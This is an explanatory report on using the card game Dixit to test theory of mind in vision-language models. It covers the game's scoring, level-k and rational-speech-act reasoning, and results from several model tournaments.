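# Testing theory of mind in vision-language models with games of anticipating other players' choices

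## Theory of mind, vision-language models and the rules of Dixit

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to use these to predict or influence their actions. Psychologists first looked for it in apes and young children. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for it in vision-language models, AI systems that take in pictures as well as text. They have the models play games that reward players for predicting what others will choose. In one of these games, Dixit, a player describes a picture and scores if some but not all of the others pick it out.

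### The false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* whether an ape could work out what a person wants or knows. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems. Having a theory of mind, as they defined it, means attributing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them predicts behaviour. The states they list include purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

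A lot of behaviour is easy to predict without considering what people believe. If Sally wants her marble and it is in the basket, someone who knows only where the marble is will correctly predict where she looks. A useful test therefore needs a case in which a person's belief is false. Wimmer and Perner created one in a puppet play, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to test whether autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to others.

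In their story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it?

Sally will look in the basket. To predict this, a child has to consider both that Sally wants the marble and that she believes it is where she left it (Leslie, 2000). Anne has moved the marble to the box, so that belief is false. A child who tracks only the marble will point to the box, so we also learn something from the wrong answer. Most children answer correctly by about the age of four (Leslie, 1994).

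Failure is harder to interpret than success because the story also requires memory and attention. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik designed in 1990. Sally photographs a ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. This is about as difficult as the original question but doesn't require reasoning about beliefs, so a child who fails both tasks may have a problem unrelated to understanding other minds. Tests on machines also need a control for success, since a program may pass without attributing beliefs to anybody.

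Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Gross, in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, illustrates the two levels with the same dolls. "I think Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a first-order belief, a belief about the world. "I think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" concerns a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. That someone else can be the person doing the reasoning, as when I work out what another player thinks I think. Card players constantly deal with second-order beliefs. They also have to act on their conclusions, which is why some researchers separate literal theory of mind (predicting another agent correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting well on the prediction).

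### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, which some papers call a multimodal language model, is a language model that accepts images alongside text. An encoder converts each picture into numbers of the same form the model uses for words, and the model then produces text, a piece at a time, from the pictures and words together. Because the model outputs only text, an ordinary program has to deal the cards, send the pictures with an instruction, read the reply and keep the score.

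In *DIXITWORLD* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models play one another in an environment called DixitArena. The program shows a model its hand of four cards and tells it to return the number of one card with at most 50 words of reasoning. A second request has the model write the clue, and separate requests cover choosing a decoy and voting. *Can They Dixit?* (Balepur, Nguyen and Ki, 2025) divides the game in much the same way and puts the rules and scoring at the top of every request. A model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to supply any information the model needs about earlier rounds.

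### How a round of Dixit works

Games differ in how far the players want the same thing. In a cooperative game such as Hanabi, they all win or lose together. Hanabi players build ordered stacks of coloured cards without seeing their own hands. Hints are scarce and may give only a colour or a number, so players infer more from a hint than it states. If someone has just played the red 1 and a teammate is then told that one of her cards is red, she can guess that it is the red 2. In a competitive game such as Werewolf, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are townspeople. By day everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect, and by night the werewolves remove a townsperson, so the werewolves have to deceive the others to survive.

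In a mixed-motive game, which some papers call "cooperative-competitive", the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Dixit is a mixed-motive game because the clue-giver and a player who understands the clue can both earn points, but they are also competing to win, and the clue-giver earns nothing unless another player guesses wrong.

Roubira published Dixit in 2008, and it won the Spiel des Jahres, a German game-of-the-year award, in 2010. It has 84 cards with surreal storybook illustrations. Four to six people usually play, with six cards each. Kunda and Rabkina (2020), in *Creative Captioning*, set out the published rules, under which a round goes like this:

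1. One player, the storyteller, secretly chooses a card from their hand, gives a clue to it and lays it face down. The clue can be a word, a line from a poem, a film title or even a noise. The chosen card is the target.
2. Each of the other players, the listeners, picks a card from their own hand that fits the clue and adds it face down. These cards are the decoys.
3. The storyteller shuffles the cards and turns them all face up.
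4. Each listener votes in secret for the card they believe is the storyteller's. They cannot vote for their own.
5. The players reveal the votes and count the points.

Everyone then draws back up to six cards, and the next player clockwise becomes the storyteller. The game ends when somebody reaches 30 points or the deck runs out.

The storyteller's points depend only on how many listeners find the target. With *n* players there are *n* − 1 listeners. If *v* of them vote for the target, the storyteller earns 3 points when 0 < *v* < *n* − 1, and nothing when *v* is 0 or *n* − 1. The middle outcome is partial success. The listeners' points are a little more involved:

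| Listeners who find the target | Storyteller | Each listener |
|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 3 | 3 if right, 0 if wrong, plus 1 for every vote their decoy drew |
| All | 0 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 2, plus 1 for every vote their decoy drew |

Mo and colleagues reproduce a round played by four models. The storyteller's clue was "Silent echoes in the hollow hall". Card 1 showed a puppet on strings against a dark, stage-like background, and card 2 showed a man on floating stairs leading to a door. Card 3 was listener C's decoy. Card 4, the target, showed a bare room with a mounted deer's head, a cat and a puddle. Listeners A and C voted for the room, and B voted for the puppet. Only A received a bonus point, so the puppet must have been A's decoy and the stairs B's.

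| Player | Card played | Vote | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 4 (target) | – | 3 |
| Listener A | 1 | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Listener B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Listener C | 3 | 4 | 3 |

B's mistake gave the storyteller all 3 points and gave A an extra one. In its printed reasoning, C checks each picture in turn against the words "silent", "echoes" and "hall". The reasoning contains nothing about what the storyteller might have intended or what the other listeners might do, but C still voted correctly.

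If B had voted for the room as well, every listener would have been right and the storyteller would have scored nothing. Balepur and colleagues follow the published rule and give each listener 2 points in this case, while DixitArena gives each of them 3. (When every listener is wrong, both give 2 plus bonuses.) An obvious clue therefore leaves the storyteller 3 points behind every listener in DixitArena, but only 2 behind under the published rule. A correct vote is always worth 3 points in DixitArena, whereas under the published rule it is worth only 2 if all the other listeners are right too. Point totals from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

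### Dixit as a challenge for AI

Kunda and Rabkina proposed Dixit as a "grand challenge" in 2020, before today's vision-language models existed. They used the term "creative captioning" for the general problem of writing and understanding clever or abstract captions for images. In one of their examples, a card shows a rabbit dressed as a knight facing three doors. The caption "A difficult choice among three options" fits the card without naming anything in the picture. "Monty Hall" also fits, but only for people who know the puzzle about a game-show prize behind one of three doors.

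They framed the storyteller's task as an optimisation problem. For each card *C* in the hand and each possible phrase *X*, the player has to estimate the probability of partial success, P(0 < *v* < *n* − 1 | *C*, *X*), and then choose the pair for which it is highest. If the phrase is too specific to the card, everyone finds it. If it is not specific enough, no one does. The hard part is estimating how many votes a card will attract, and for that Kunda and Rabkina listed four abilities:

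- vision, to recognise what the card shows, including its mood and cultural associations;
- language, to work out what the phrase means;
- story reasoning, to see how the picture and the phrase could belong to one story;
- social reasoning, to judge how many people will choose this card over the decoys they are likely to face.

Only the last of these is theory of mind. A player can do badly at Dixit because it misreads the picture, or fairly well because it reads pictures and phrases better than its opponents.

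Several of their conditions for a fair contest were meant to block shortcuts. The program has to play full games against people, in both roles, with cards that nobody at the table has seen before, so that it cannot work out in advance which phrases go with which card. The human players must be strangers to one another, so that they cannot use private jokes that no program could interpret. They must also not know which player is the program, because they would then change the game by voting based on how they think a machine plays. All communication is in text, with a limit of perhaps four words on a clue, and the program must be able to explain its choices.

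Kunda and Rabkina expected the challenge to last one to two decades. They thought language models such as GPT-3, then the newest, would struggle with it because they believed such models find patterns in text without understanding it, and because Dixit requires going back and forth between images and words. They acknowledged that the models' success with poetry suggested otherwise.

The Dixit programs of that period mostly matched pictures with words, a narrower task than Kunda and Rabkina had in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Card Games*, by Hendrix and Spronck, gives the clearest account of how far this can go. Their program only guessed the target from a clue. It relied on 55,101 rounds that people had played on a games website and on lists of words that the researchers had written by hand for each of the 84 cards, and it used no computer vision. It first checked whether an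 earlier player had given the same clue and, if so, picked the card on the table that the clue had most often referred to. Otherwise, it searched Google for the clue and checked whether the resulting links had also come up for earlier clues. As a last resort, it compared the words of the clue with the words most distinctive of each card.

On 5,510 test clues, the best version was right 44.7% of the time, while the human players in the same data averaged 45.6%. People find this hard. With four cards on the table they were right 53.1% of the time, compared with a third for a listener who ruled out their own card and guessed. The program's accuracy varied widely. It was right 68.7% of the time when it had the exact clue on record (about one clue in six), but 33.8% when it had to fall back on comparing words (about two-thirds of clues). Much of its success came from its record of what other people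 had said about the same 84 cards, and the rule about unseen cards would have removed that advantage.

This result plays a role similar to that of the false photograph. The program voted almost as accurately as people do, even though it had no representation of the storyteller or anyone else. A good voting score on familiar cards is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

Other programs used images directly. In *An approach to human cognition based on AI player creation*, Iwata, Suzuki and Arita (2020) built a player that could take part in every phase of a game with people. It combined a Google image-labelling service with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* that it was as good as the human players or worse at giving clues, and worse than them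 at choosing decoys and voting, though the test was a single game of 15 turns. In 2023 Wei matched cards to clues with a neural network that had learned visual concepts from natural language, and in 2024 Chang used the same network to select clues. Both evaluated their programs on logs of human games from an archive of about 116,000 rounds.

Game logs are most useful for the listener's task, since each round records which card was the target. They are less useful for a storyteller's new clue, because no one has voted on it. In *Evaluation focused on the relevance of hints for implementing Dixit game AI*, Tanzawa, Tsubokura and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by having annotators score how closely each clue related to its card, reasoning that the relation should be neither too close nor too loose. They compared three human clue-writers with one program on only 20 cards. The program's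 clues had the lowest median relevance and varied the most.

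## Which choices in the game require reasoning about other players

The three decisions in Dixit (giving a clue, choosing a decoy and voting) differ in how much a player gains by thinking about the other players. A listener can vote well just by comparing the pictures with the clue, but the value of a clue or decoy depends entirely on how it affects other people's votes. Probabilities below without a source are original calculations from the published scoring rule.

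### Voting

Kunda and Rabkina treat voting as a probability problem. Given the clue *X*, a listener should vote for the card *C* with the highest P(*C* is the target | *X*). The listener can mostly ignore how the other listeners will vote, because a correct vote always earns more than a wrong one. If the others all vote correctly, a correct vote earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0. If only some of them do, a correct vote earns 3 and a wrong one 0, and if none do, a correct vote earns 3 and a wrong one 2.

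The simplest way to vote without reasoning about other players is to pick the card that best fits the clue. Hendrix and Spronck's program did little more than this, aided by a record of old clues, and came within a percentage point of human accuracy. Mo and colleagues' DixitBench removes the other players entirely. It consists of 252 multiple-choice questions, each with a clue, the target and five wrong pictures that the researchers selected by how similar their captions were to the target's. Across six models, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on these questions correlated with listener results in actual play at *r* = 0.947. Six models is a small sample, but voting in the game seems to draw on much the same ability as matching clues to pictures outside it.

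A listener who thinks about the storyteller can sometimes do better. Suppose the clue is "Time" and one card shows an enormous clock. A storyteller holding that card would have expected everyone to find it and avoided the clue, so the clock is probably a decoy. This reasoning works only if the storyteller avoids obvious clues. A listener who applies it to a storyteller who simply describes the picture will reject the right card.

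The other listeners start to matter near the end of a game. When the storyteller is within 3 points of winning, Kunda and Rabkina suggest that a listener might vote for the card least likely to be the target, to stop the storyteller from scoring. With three listeners, this works only if the other two are both wrong. If they are both right, a deliberate mistake lets the storyteller score, and if they split, the storyteller scores either way. Suppose each of the others independently finds the target with probability *p*. A deliberate mistake then blocks the storyteller with probability (1 − *p*)², and a correct vote with probability *p*². The mistake is better only if *p* is below one half, so the listener has to judge how the other two will read the clue.

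### Choosing a decoy

The best decoy is the card in the player's hand that will draw the most votes. A player who ignored what others think would play the card that best fits the clue. This is a good strategy because the other listeners also vote largely by fit, but the best-fitting card may not draw the most votes.

Suppose the clue is again "Monty Hall" and a listener holds pictures of a grand hall and a goat. In the Monty Hall puzzle, goats are behind the two losing doors. Players who know the puzzle may vote for the goat, while those who don't will probably vote for the hall. To choose the better decoy, the listener has to consider what the other players know, because how well each picture matches the clue isn't enough to decide.

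Even so, decoy points are a weak measure of this skill because players earn so few of them. If *m* listeners each vote correctly with probability *p*, their *m* decoys share *m*(1 − *p*) wrong votes on average, or 1 − *p* each. At the 53.1% accuracy of the people in Hendrix and Spronck's four-player games, that is about 0.47 points per decoy, whereas a correct vote usually earns 3. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) had seven models play a game with Dixit's rules and computer-generated pictures. The models averaged between 1.23 (Gemma 3 27B) and 1.91 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) points a game from decoys, while their average totals ranged from 24 to 28.

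A successful decoy can also help the storyteller. In the round with the clue about the hollow hall, B's vote for A's puppet raised A's score from 2 points to 4 under the published rule, but it also raised the storyteller's from 0 to 3. As a result, A outscored the storyteller by only 1 point instead of 2. A player trying to win has to consider who benefits from a wrong vote as well as how likely it is.

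### Giving a clue

The storyteller's aim is partial success. Suppose that each of the *m* listeners finds the target independently with probability *p*. They all find it with probability *p*^*m*, and they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of partial success is what remains:

P(partial success) = 1 − *p*^*m* − (1 − *p*)^*m*

With three listeners this simplifies to 3*p*(1 − *p*).

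| Clue | Four players (*m* = 3) | Six players (*m* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone finds it (*p* = 0.95) | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Each listener is as likely to find it as not (*p* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Human average (*p* = 0.53 and 0.40) | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Listeners guess blindly (*p* = 1/3 and 1/5) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The human averages are Hendrix and Spronck's. The blind guesses assume that each listener rules out their own card.

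With three listeners and *p* = 0.95, a storyteller who ignores other minds and accurately describes the picture scores in one round out of seven. One who says something meaningless scores nearly five times as often, as long as the listeners guess at random. Any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the storyteller in a four-player game at least a 63% chance of scoring, so a rough sense of what counts as vague is enough to score often. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the storyteller reasoned about the other players. Kommers and colleagues found in pilot studies that hopelessly vague clues did score by luck.

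Decoys make this trick less likely to work. Balepur and colleagues argue that if the clue is random and someone else holds a card that fits it better, most players will vote for that card and the storyteller will get nothing. Suppose there are four players, each listener has six cards, and everyone agrees perfectly on how well each card fits the clue. A random clue is no more likely to fit the target than any other card, but each decoy is the best fit of six cards. The storyteller then scores only when the target is the second-best fit on the table, because the owner of the best decoy can't vote for it and votes for the target, while the other two listeners vote for the decoy. This happens with probability 3 × (1/13 − 1/19), or about 7%.

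A meaningless clue succeeds 67% of the time if listeners vote at random and 7% of the time if they share one idea of what fits. Real groups of players fall somewhere in between. Weak listeners can't defend against such a clue because doing so requires them to play good decoys and recognise one another's.

Kunda and Rabkina also consider a storyteller who wants to get ahead of the others as well as score. The other players earn least in a successful round when exactly one of them finds the target. Kunda and Rabkina propose minimising the expected number of correct votes while keeping it above zero. An expectation of 0.1 votes meets that condition but usually means that nobody finds the target, so it makes more sense to maximise the chance of exactly one correct vote. With three independent listeners, each finding the target with probability *p*, that chance is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². It peaks at *p*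 = 1/3, which is awkwardly the same value that blind guessing produces.

The analysis so far treats the listeners as interchangeable. Under that assumption, a storyteller with three independent listeners has at most a 0.75 chance of partial success, where some but not all of them find the card. A storyteller who knows the individual listeners can do better. *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a caption that only a listener who has read Harry Potter will understand. If that listener is certain to find the card and the other two guess among three cards, the storyteller fails only when both guess correctly. This has a one in nine chance of happening, so the chance of partial success is 0.89.

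Hendrix and Spronck describe how people construct clues of this kind. Some clues relate directly to the picture, such as "The Truman Show" for a card that resembles a scene from the film. Others take a second step, such as "Cue the sun", a line from the film, which excludes anyone who doesn't know the line. Hendrix and Spronck say that clues with three or four steps are possible in theory but that players don't use them.

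### When listeners vote alike

The formula assumes independent votes, but listeners who see the same pictures and share a culture will often make the same choice. A simple way to include this is to suppose that with probability *r* they all vote as one, and that otherwise they vote independently. Whenever they vote as one, they are all right or all wrong, and the storyteller gets nothing. The chance of partial success becomes

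(1 − *r*) × [1 − *p*^*m* − (1 − *p*)^*m*]

With *p* = 0.5, three listeners and *r* = 0.5, it drops from 0.75 to 0.375.

Human games allow a rough estimate of *r*. If players voted independently with the 53.1% accuracy that Hendrix and Spronck found, about 75% of four-player rounds would end in partial success. Kommers and colleagues found partial success in 60.0% of 200 four-player rounds from the same games website. An *r* of about 0.2 would explain the difference, but so would variation among the clues, because very easy and very hard clues also produce many unanimous rounds. Players' tendency to vote together on a given clue may therefore be smaller than this estimate.

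When the listeners are copies of one model, *r* moves towards 1, and at *r* = 1 no storyteller can score, however good the clue. In practice, *r* stays a little below 1 because researchers usually have models sample their answers with some randomness, and because the copies hold different cards and can't vote for their own, so they don't all choose from the same set. Still, a model that seems to be a bad storyteller may just have had listeners that vote alike. This matters when interpreting results such as Mo and colleagues' finding that over 78% of storyteller rounds earned no points.

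Using a mix of models as listeners helps. Kommers and colleagues tried four small models as listeners (Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-8B). Pairs of models chose the same card 45% of the time on average, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four cards. All four agreed in only 14% of the rounds where all cast valid votes.

### Level-k reasoning and the rational speech act model

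A storyteller can think about what listeners will do, and listeners can take this into account when predicting what the storyteller will do. Two theories describe how many levels of this reasoning players use.

Level-k reasoning comes from behavioural game theory. As Zhang and Sarkar (2026) define it in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, a level-0 player forms no beliefs about the others and follows some fixed habit. A level-1 player believes the others are at level 0 and makes the best response to that. A level-2 player makes the best response to level 1. In general, a level-*k* player's action is *a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)), where BR means "best response to".

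*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) credits level-k reasoning to Nagel (1995) and to Stahl and Wilson (1995), and calls the "beauty contest" the standard way to measure it in people. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that the equilibrium is zero, which corresponds to infinite depth of reasoning, and that people often guess higher.

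The rational speech act model applies the same sort of recursion to language. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present the basic version as three layers. For a clue *u* and a card *s*, they are:

- a literal listener, L0(*s* | *u*), who divides belief among the cards according to how well the clue fits them;
- a speaker, S1(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α[log L0(*s* | *u*) − cost(*u*)]), who simulates the literal listener and favours clues that would lead that listener to the right card;
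- a pragmatic listener, L1(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S1(*u* | *s*), who asks which card would have made the speaker choose this clue.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", P(*s*) is how likely each card was before the clue, and α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best clue. With α = 1 and equal costs, the speaker chooses clues in proportion to L0.

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener who hears "blue" considers the two blue objects equally likely. A pragmatic listener gives the blue square a 60% probability, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

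Now take an invented Dixit table with three cards. The target is a lighthouse in a storm, and the other two show a candle in a window and a fox carrying a lantern. Three listeners vote independently, and to keep things simple, none of them owns a card on the table. The storyteller is considering three clues. Suppose a literal listener would choose as follows:

| Clue | Lighthouse (target) | Candle | Fox |
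|---|---|---|---|
| "Lighthouse" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "Safe harbour" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "A light in the dark" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A pragmatic listener considers what an ordinary helpful speaker would say about each card. For the lighthouse, the three clues have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the speaker uses them with probabilities 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. For the candle and the fox, the weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.25, which give probabilities of 0, 0.29 and 0.71. A pragmatic listener who hears the third clue, "A light in the dark", therefore gives the lighthouse a probability of 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.71 + 0.71), or 0.13, because a speaker who meant the lighthouse would probably have said something clearer.

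The storyteller's prospects now depend on who is listening:

| Clue | Literal listener finds target | Storyteller scores | Pragmatic listener finds target | Storyteller scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lighthouse" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Safe harbour" | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| "A light in the dark" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The best clue is "A light in the dark" for literal listeners and "Safe harbour" for pragmatic ones, even though the pictures, the words and how well they fit each other are the same in both cases.

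Level-k reasoning sharpens this result. A level-0 storyteller uses the clue that fits best, "Lighthouse", and never scores. A level-1 storyteller expects listeners to vote by fit and says "A light in the dark". But a level-1 listener expects a level-0 storyteller, who would use those words only for the candle or the fox, and so never votes for the lighthouse. The level-2 storyteller's only remaining clue is "Safe harbour", which no level-0 storyteller would use for any of the three cards. If we assume that a listener who hears it votes by fit, the storyteller scores with probability 0.48.

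One objection to using the rational speech act model here is that its speaker wants to be understood, whereas a Dixit storyteller wants only some of the listeners to understand. A listener who knows the rules would therefore expect the storyteller to avoid "Lighthouse". Suppose the listener imagines a storyteller who picks clues in proportion to their chance of partial success with literal listeners. The listener then finds the target with probability 0.38 after "Safe harbour" and 0.31 after "A light in the dark", and the storyteller's chances of partial success are 0.70 and 0.64. "Safe harbour" is still slightly better. The storyteller needs some idea of which kind of listener is at the table, and loses points by misjudging how deeply they reason.

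*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) numbers the layers of reasoning that speakers and listeners do about each other in one sequence, where the first pragmatic listener is L2 and the speaker who anticipates that listener is S3. Research on human communication has mostly gone no further than S3, and there is evidence that people can interpret an S3 speaker's messages as an L2 listener would.

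### Telling a model of other players from picture matching

In the lighthouse example, each of the first three levels leads to a different clue, so an observer could infer the level from the choice. Most games don't allow this. Zhang and Sarkar use the term "level-K distinguishability" for the requirement that no two levels up to some depth *K* lead to the same action. They show that it fails in a familiar bargaining game, where two players each demand part of a pool of items and get nothing if their demands overlap. If a level-0 player demands some bundle, a level-1 player's best response is to demand everything else, and a level-2 player's best response to that is to demand the original bundle. An observer therefore can't tell a level-2 player from a level-0 player by their demands.

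Dixit scores often have the same problem. A storyteller who says "A light in the dark" may have calculated that half the listeners would find the card, or may simply tend to give vague clues. Total points are an even worse measure. In Ahuja and colleagues' tournament, clues, correct votes and decoys together account for only 8 to 11 of each model's 24 to 28 points. The rest presumably comes from the 2 points that every listener receives when a storyteller fails, so a model's total depends heavily on how often its opponents fail as storytellers.

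A better test would keep the picture fixed and change the audience. A player that models its listeners should then change its clue in a predictable direction, while one that only matches pictures with words has no reason to. Singh and colleagues built a game like this, in which a speaker model describes a picture and earns a reward when one listener picks it out from three others and a second listener does not. The first listener sees the pictures normally, and the second sees altered versions. Before training, the speaker described one picture as "the yellow jacket with a black hood". After training with a second listener who saw only blurred shapes, it said "a hooded jacket". After training with one who saw no colour, it said "yellow". In both set-ups, the second listener's accuracy fell to chance.

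The speaker learned to adapt to its audience by trial and error over thousands of rewarded attempts, with a separate training run for each pair of listeners. That doesn't show that it could work out what an unfamiliar listener would see. To show that, a model has to adjust to new information about the other players without being trained on them.

Ahuja and colleagues came closer to this by changing what the listeners knew. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same ten short stories, which a third player, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not have. In one condition they told the two models that they shared the stories. In the other, the models had to find this out with the help of a memory of the last three rounds. GPT-5 referred to the stories in 93% of its clues when told they were shared and in 20% when not told. Its average storyteller score fell from 4.8 to 1.2, out of a maximum of about 11.

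Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently. It referred to the stories in 96% of its clues when told and in 83% when not, and its score went from 5.4 to 6.0. But its written reasoning showed awareness that the stories were shared in 96% of cases in the first condition and only 5% in the second. It seems to have used the stories because they were available, and the clues happened to suit the one listener who had read them. Someone who looked only at the scores in the second condition might have concluded that Gemini had reasoned well about its listeners.

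A useful test would have the storyteller predict each listener's vote before the cards are turned over. The predictions measure literal theory of mind if they match the actual votes better than predictions based only on how well each card fits the clue. The test of functional theory of mind is whether the storyteller then changes the clue to suit those predictions. A model might misjudge its listeners, or it might judge them correctly and still just describe the picture.

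Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that working out how other players reason may be harder than choosing a response to them. In August 2026 they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, on four number games designed to distinguish levels of reasoning. The models generally responded at the right level when a description conveyed the opponent's depth of reasoning, even if the opponent reasoned many steps ahead. Their accuracy dropped sharply when they had only 30 of the opponent's past moves to go on, though the size of the drop varied between games.

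## Dixit tournaments between models

Three research groups have had vision-language models play full games against one another under Dixit's rules. Balepur and colleagues published their results in October 2025. Mo and colleagues released a first version of DixitWorld the same month and a longer one in July 2026. Ahuja and colleagues reported a tournament between mostly newer models in April 2026. None of the groups asked the models to predict a vote, so any evidence of theory of mind has to come from how the models played and the reasons they gave.

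### Five models and a random player

Balepur and colleagues ran 20 games with six players: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a random player. They used a deck of 100 fantasy pictures from Pinterest because the real cards are under copyright. The random player picked cards at random and took its clues from a list of 30 that GPT-4o had written beforehand.

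| Player | Average points | Average finishing position | Place on Open VLM Leaderboard | Place on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.25 | 1.73 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.55 | 2.05 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.25 | 3.08 | 18 | 19 |
| InternVL2-8B | 22.70 | 3.73 | 30 | 21 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 18.80 | 4.53 | 73 | 25 |
| Random | 8.85 | 5.90 | – | – |

The last two columns show general rankings. The Open VLM Leaderboard combines many tests of picture understanding, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. The five models rank in the same order on both as in the Dixit games.

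Every request opened with the rules and scoring. To write a clue, the model was then told to "think of a sentence or phrase that describes this image". For a decoy, it had to select the image that "best matches the caption", and for a vote, the one that it thought "belongs to the storyteller". The models were not asked how the other players might read the clue or which card they would pick. The word "describes" also conflicts with the scoring rule, since a storyteller should avoid an accurate description. A model could therefore play badly by following that instruction, regardless of its theory of mind.

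The study also reports an "accuracy" for each model's votes, which is the share of votes for cards that one PhD student judged a plausible match for the clue. Most models scored around 0.70, and GPT-4o scored over 0.80. A vote for a well-chosen decoy therefore counts as accurate, and a vote for the target may be marked inaccurate if the clue is obscure. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how far a second person would have agreed.

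The models gave a reason for every vote, and Balepur and colleagues sorted these reasons into four groups: convincing, far-fetched, referring to something that isn't in the picture, and not really reasoning (for example, just repeating the clue). The commercial models gave convincing reasons more often than the open ones. Most errors were of the last two kinds. All four groups describe how well a reason connects the clue to the picture. None is specifically for reasons such as "the storyteller would have avoided a card this obvious", so the analysis can't show whether any model reasoned that way.

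### Theory of mind or general ability

Balepur and colleagues list theory of mind among the abilities their games test, because players have to choose cards "in consideration of the other players' strategies". The game rewards this skill, but no score in the study separates it from recognising what a picture shows, and most of the points come from the part of the game that requires theory of mind least.

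Six players with six cards each hold 36 of the 100 cards, and the remaining 64 are enough to refill every hand ten times. A game therefore lasts about eleven rounds, and nobody is the storyteller more than twice. This means GPT-4o earned at most 6 of its 29.25 points from its clues. The rest came from voting, decoys and the 2 points that listeners collect when a storyteller fails. A player who reads pictures well could collect most of these points without ever thinking about the other players.

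The match with the leaderboards supports the same conclusion. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is less striking if we assume that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would beat three models small enough to run on one graphics card. That leaves 12 possible orders, and the top two models were only 0.7 points apart after 20 games. Balepur and colleagues see the match as a sign that Dixit tests many abilities at once, which is reasonable. But a test that always agrees with general rankings adds no information about theory of mind beyond what those rankings already provide.

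The random player is a weak control because beating it shows only that a model can connect clues with pictures. A better control would be a program that always picks the card with the highest computed similarity to the clue. If GPT-4o could not outscore that program, its score could be explained without theory of mind. Another option is to delete the scoring rule from the storyteller's prompt. If the clues stayed the same, the model had not been using the rule to decide how much to reveal.

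### DixitArena

Mo and colleagues score the two roles separately, which makes their study more informative. Their tournament, DixitArena, uses 84 pictures made in the style of Dixit cards. The program deals four cards to each of four seats and runs 12 rounds. To keep a lucky deal from favouring one side, the first and third seats then swap hands, as do the second and fourth, for another 12 rounds. The tournament had 21 of these 24-round matches, for a total of 504 rounds.

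The prompts give the storyteller a clearer goal than in the earlier study. They state that the storyteller scores only if some but not all listeners find its card, and they ask for a balance of ambiguity and clarity in "metaphorical and emotional language". They tell listeners to choose decoys that mislead the others. For the vote, however, they tell each listener to "evaluate all candidates and select the one that best fits", which means matching the clue to the pictures without considering the storyteller.

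Six models took part at first. If the 504 rounds were split equally, each model was the storyteller 84 times. The published scores confirm this, since each score is a multiple of 1/84. The counts and 95% intervals below are this report's own calculations from those scores.

| Model | Successful clues out of 84 | Storyteller score | 95% interval | Listener score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 32.14% | 23–43% | 49.76% |
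| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 30.95% | 22–41% | 54.05% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 20.24% | 13–30% | 49.44% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 19.05% | 12–29% | 53.89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13 | 15.48% | 9–25% | 50.79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 14.29% | 8–23% | 30.87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (added later) | 4 | 4.76% | 2–12% | 49.21% |

The six original models succeeded in 111 of the 504 rounds, so the storyteller earned nothing in 78% of rounds. Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were probably better storytellers than the two smaller Qwen models. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B could belong with either pair. The uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because Mo and colleagues ran the tournament once, with one random seed, and reused the same 84 pictures throughout. In a separate check in their appendix, the storyteller points are equivalent to 7 to 24 successes per model instead of 12 to 27. The models rank in the same order,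 but they don't explain the difference.

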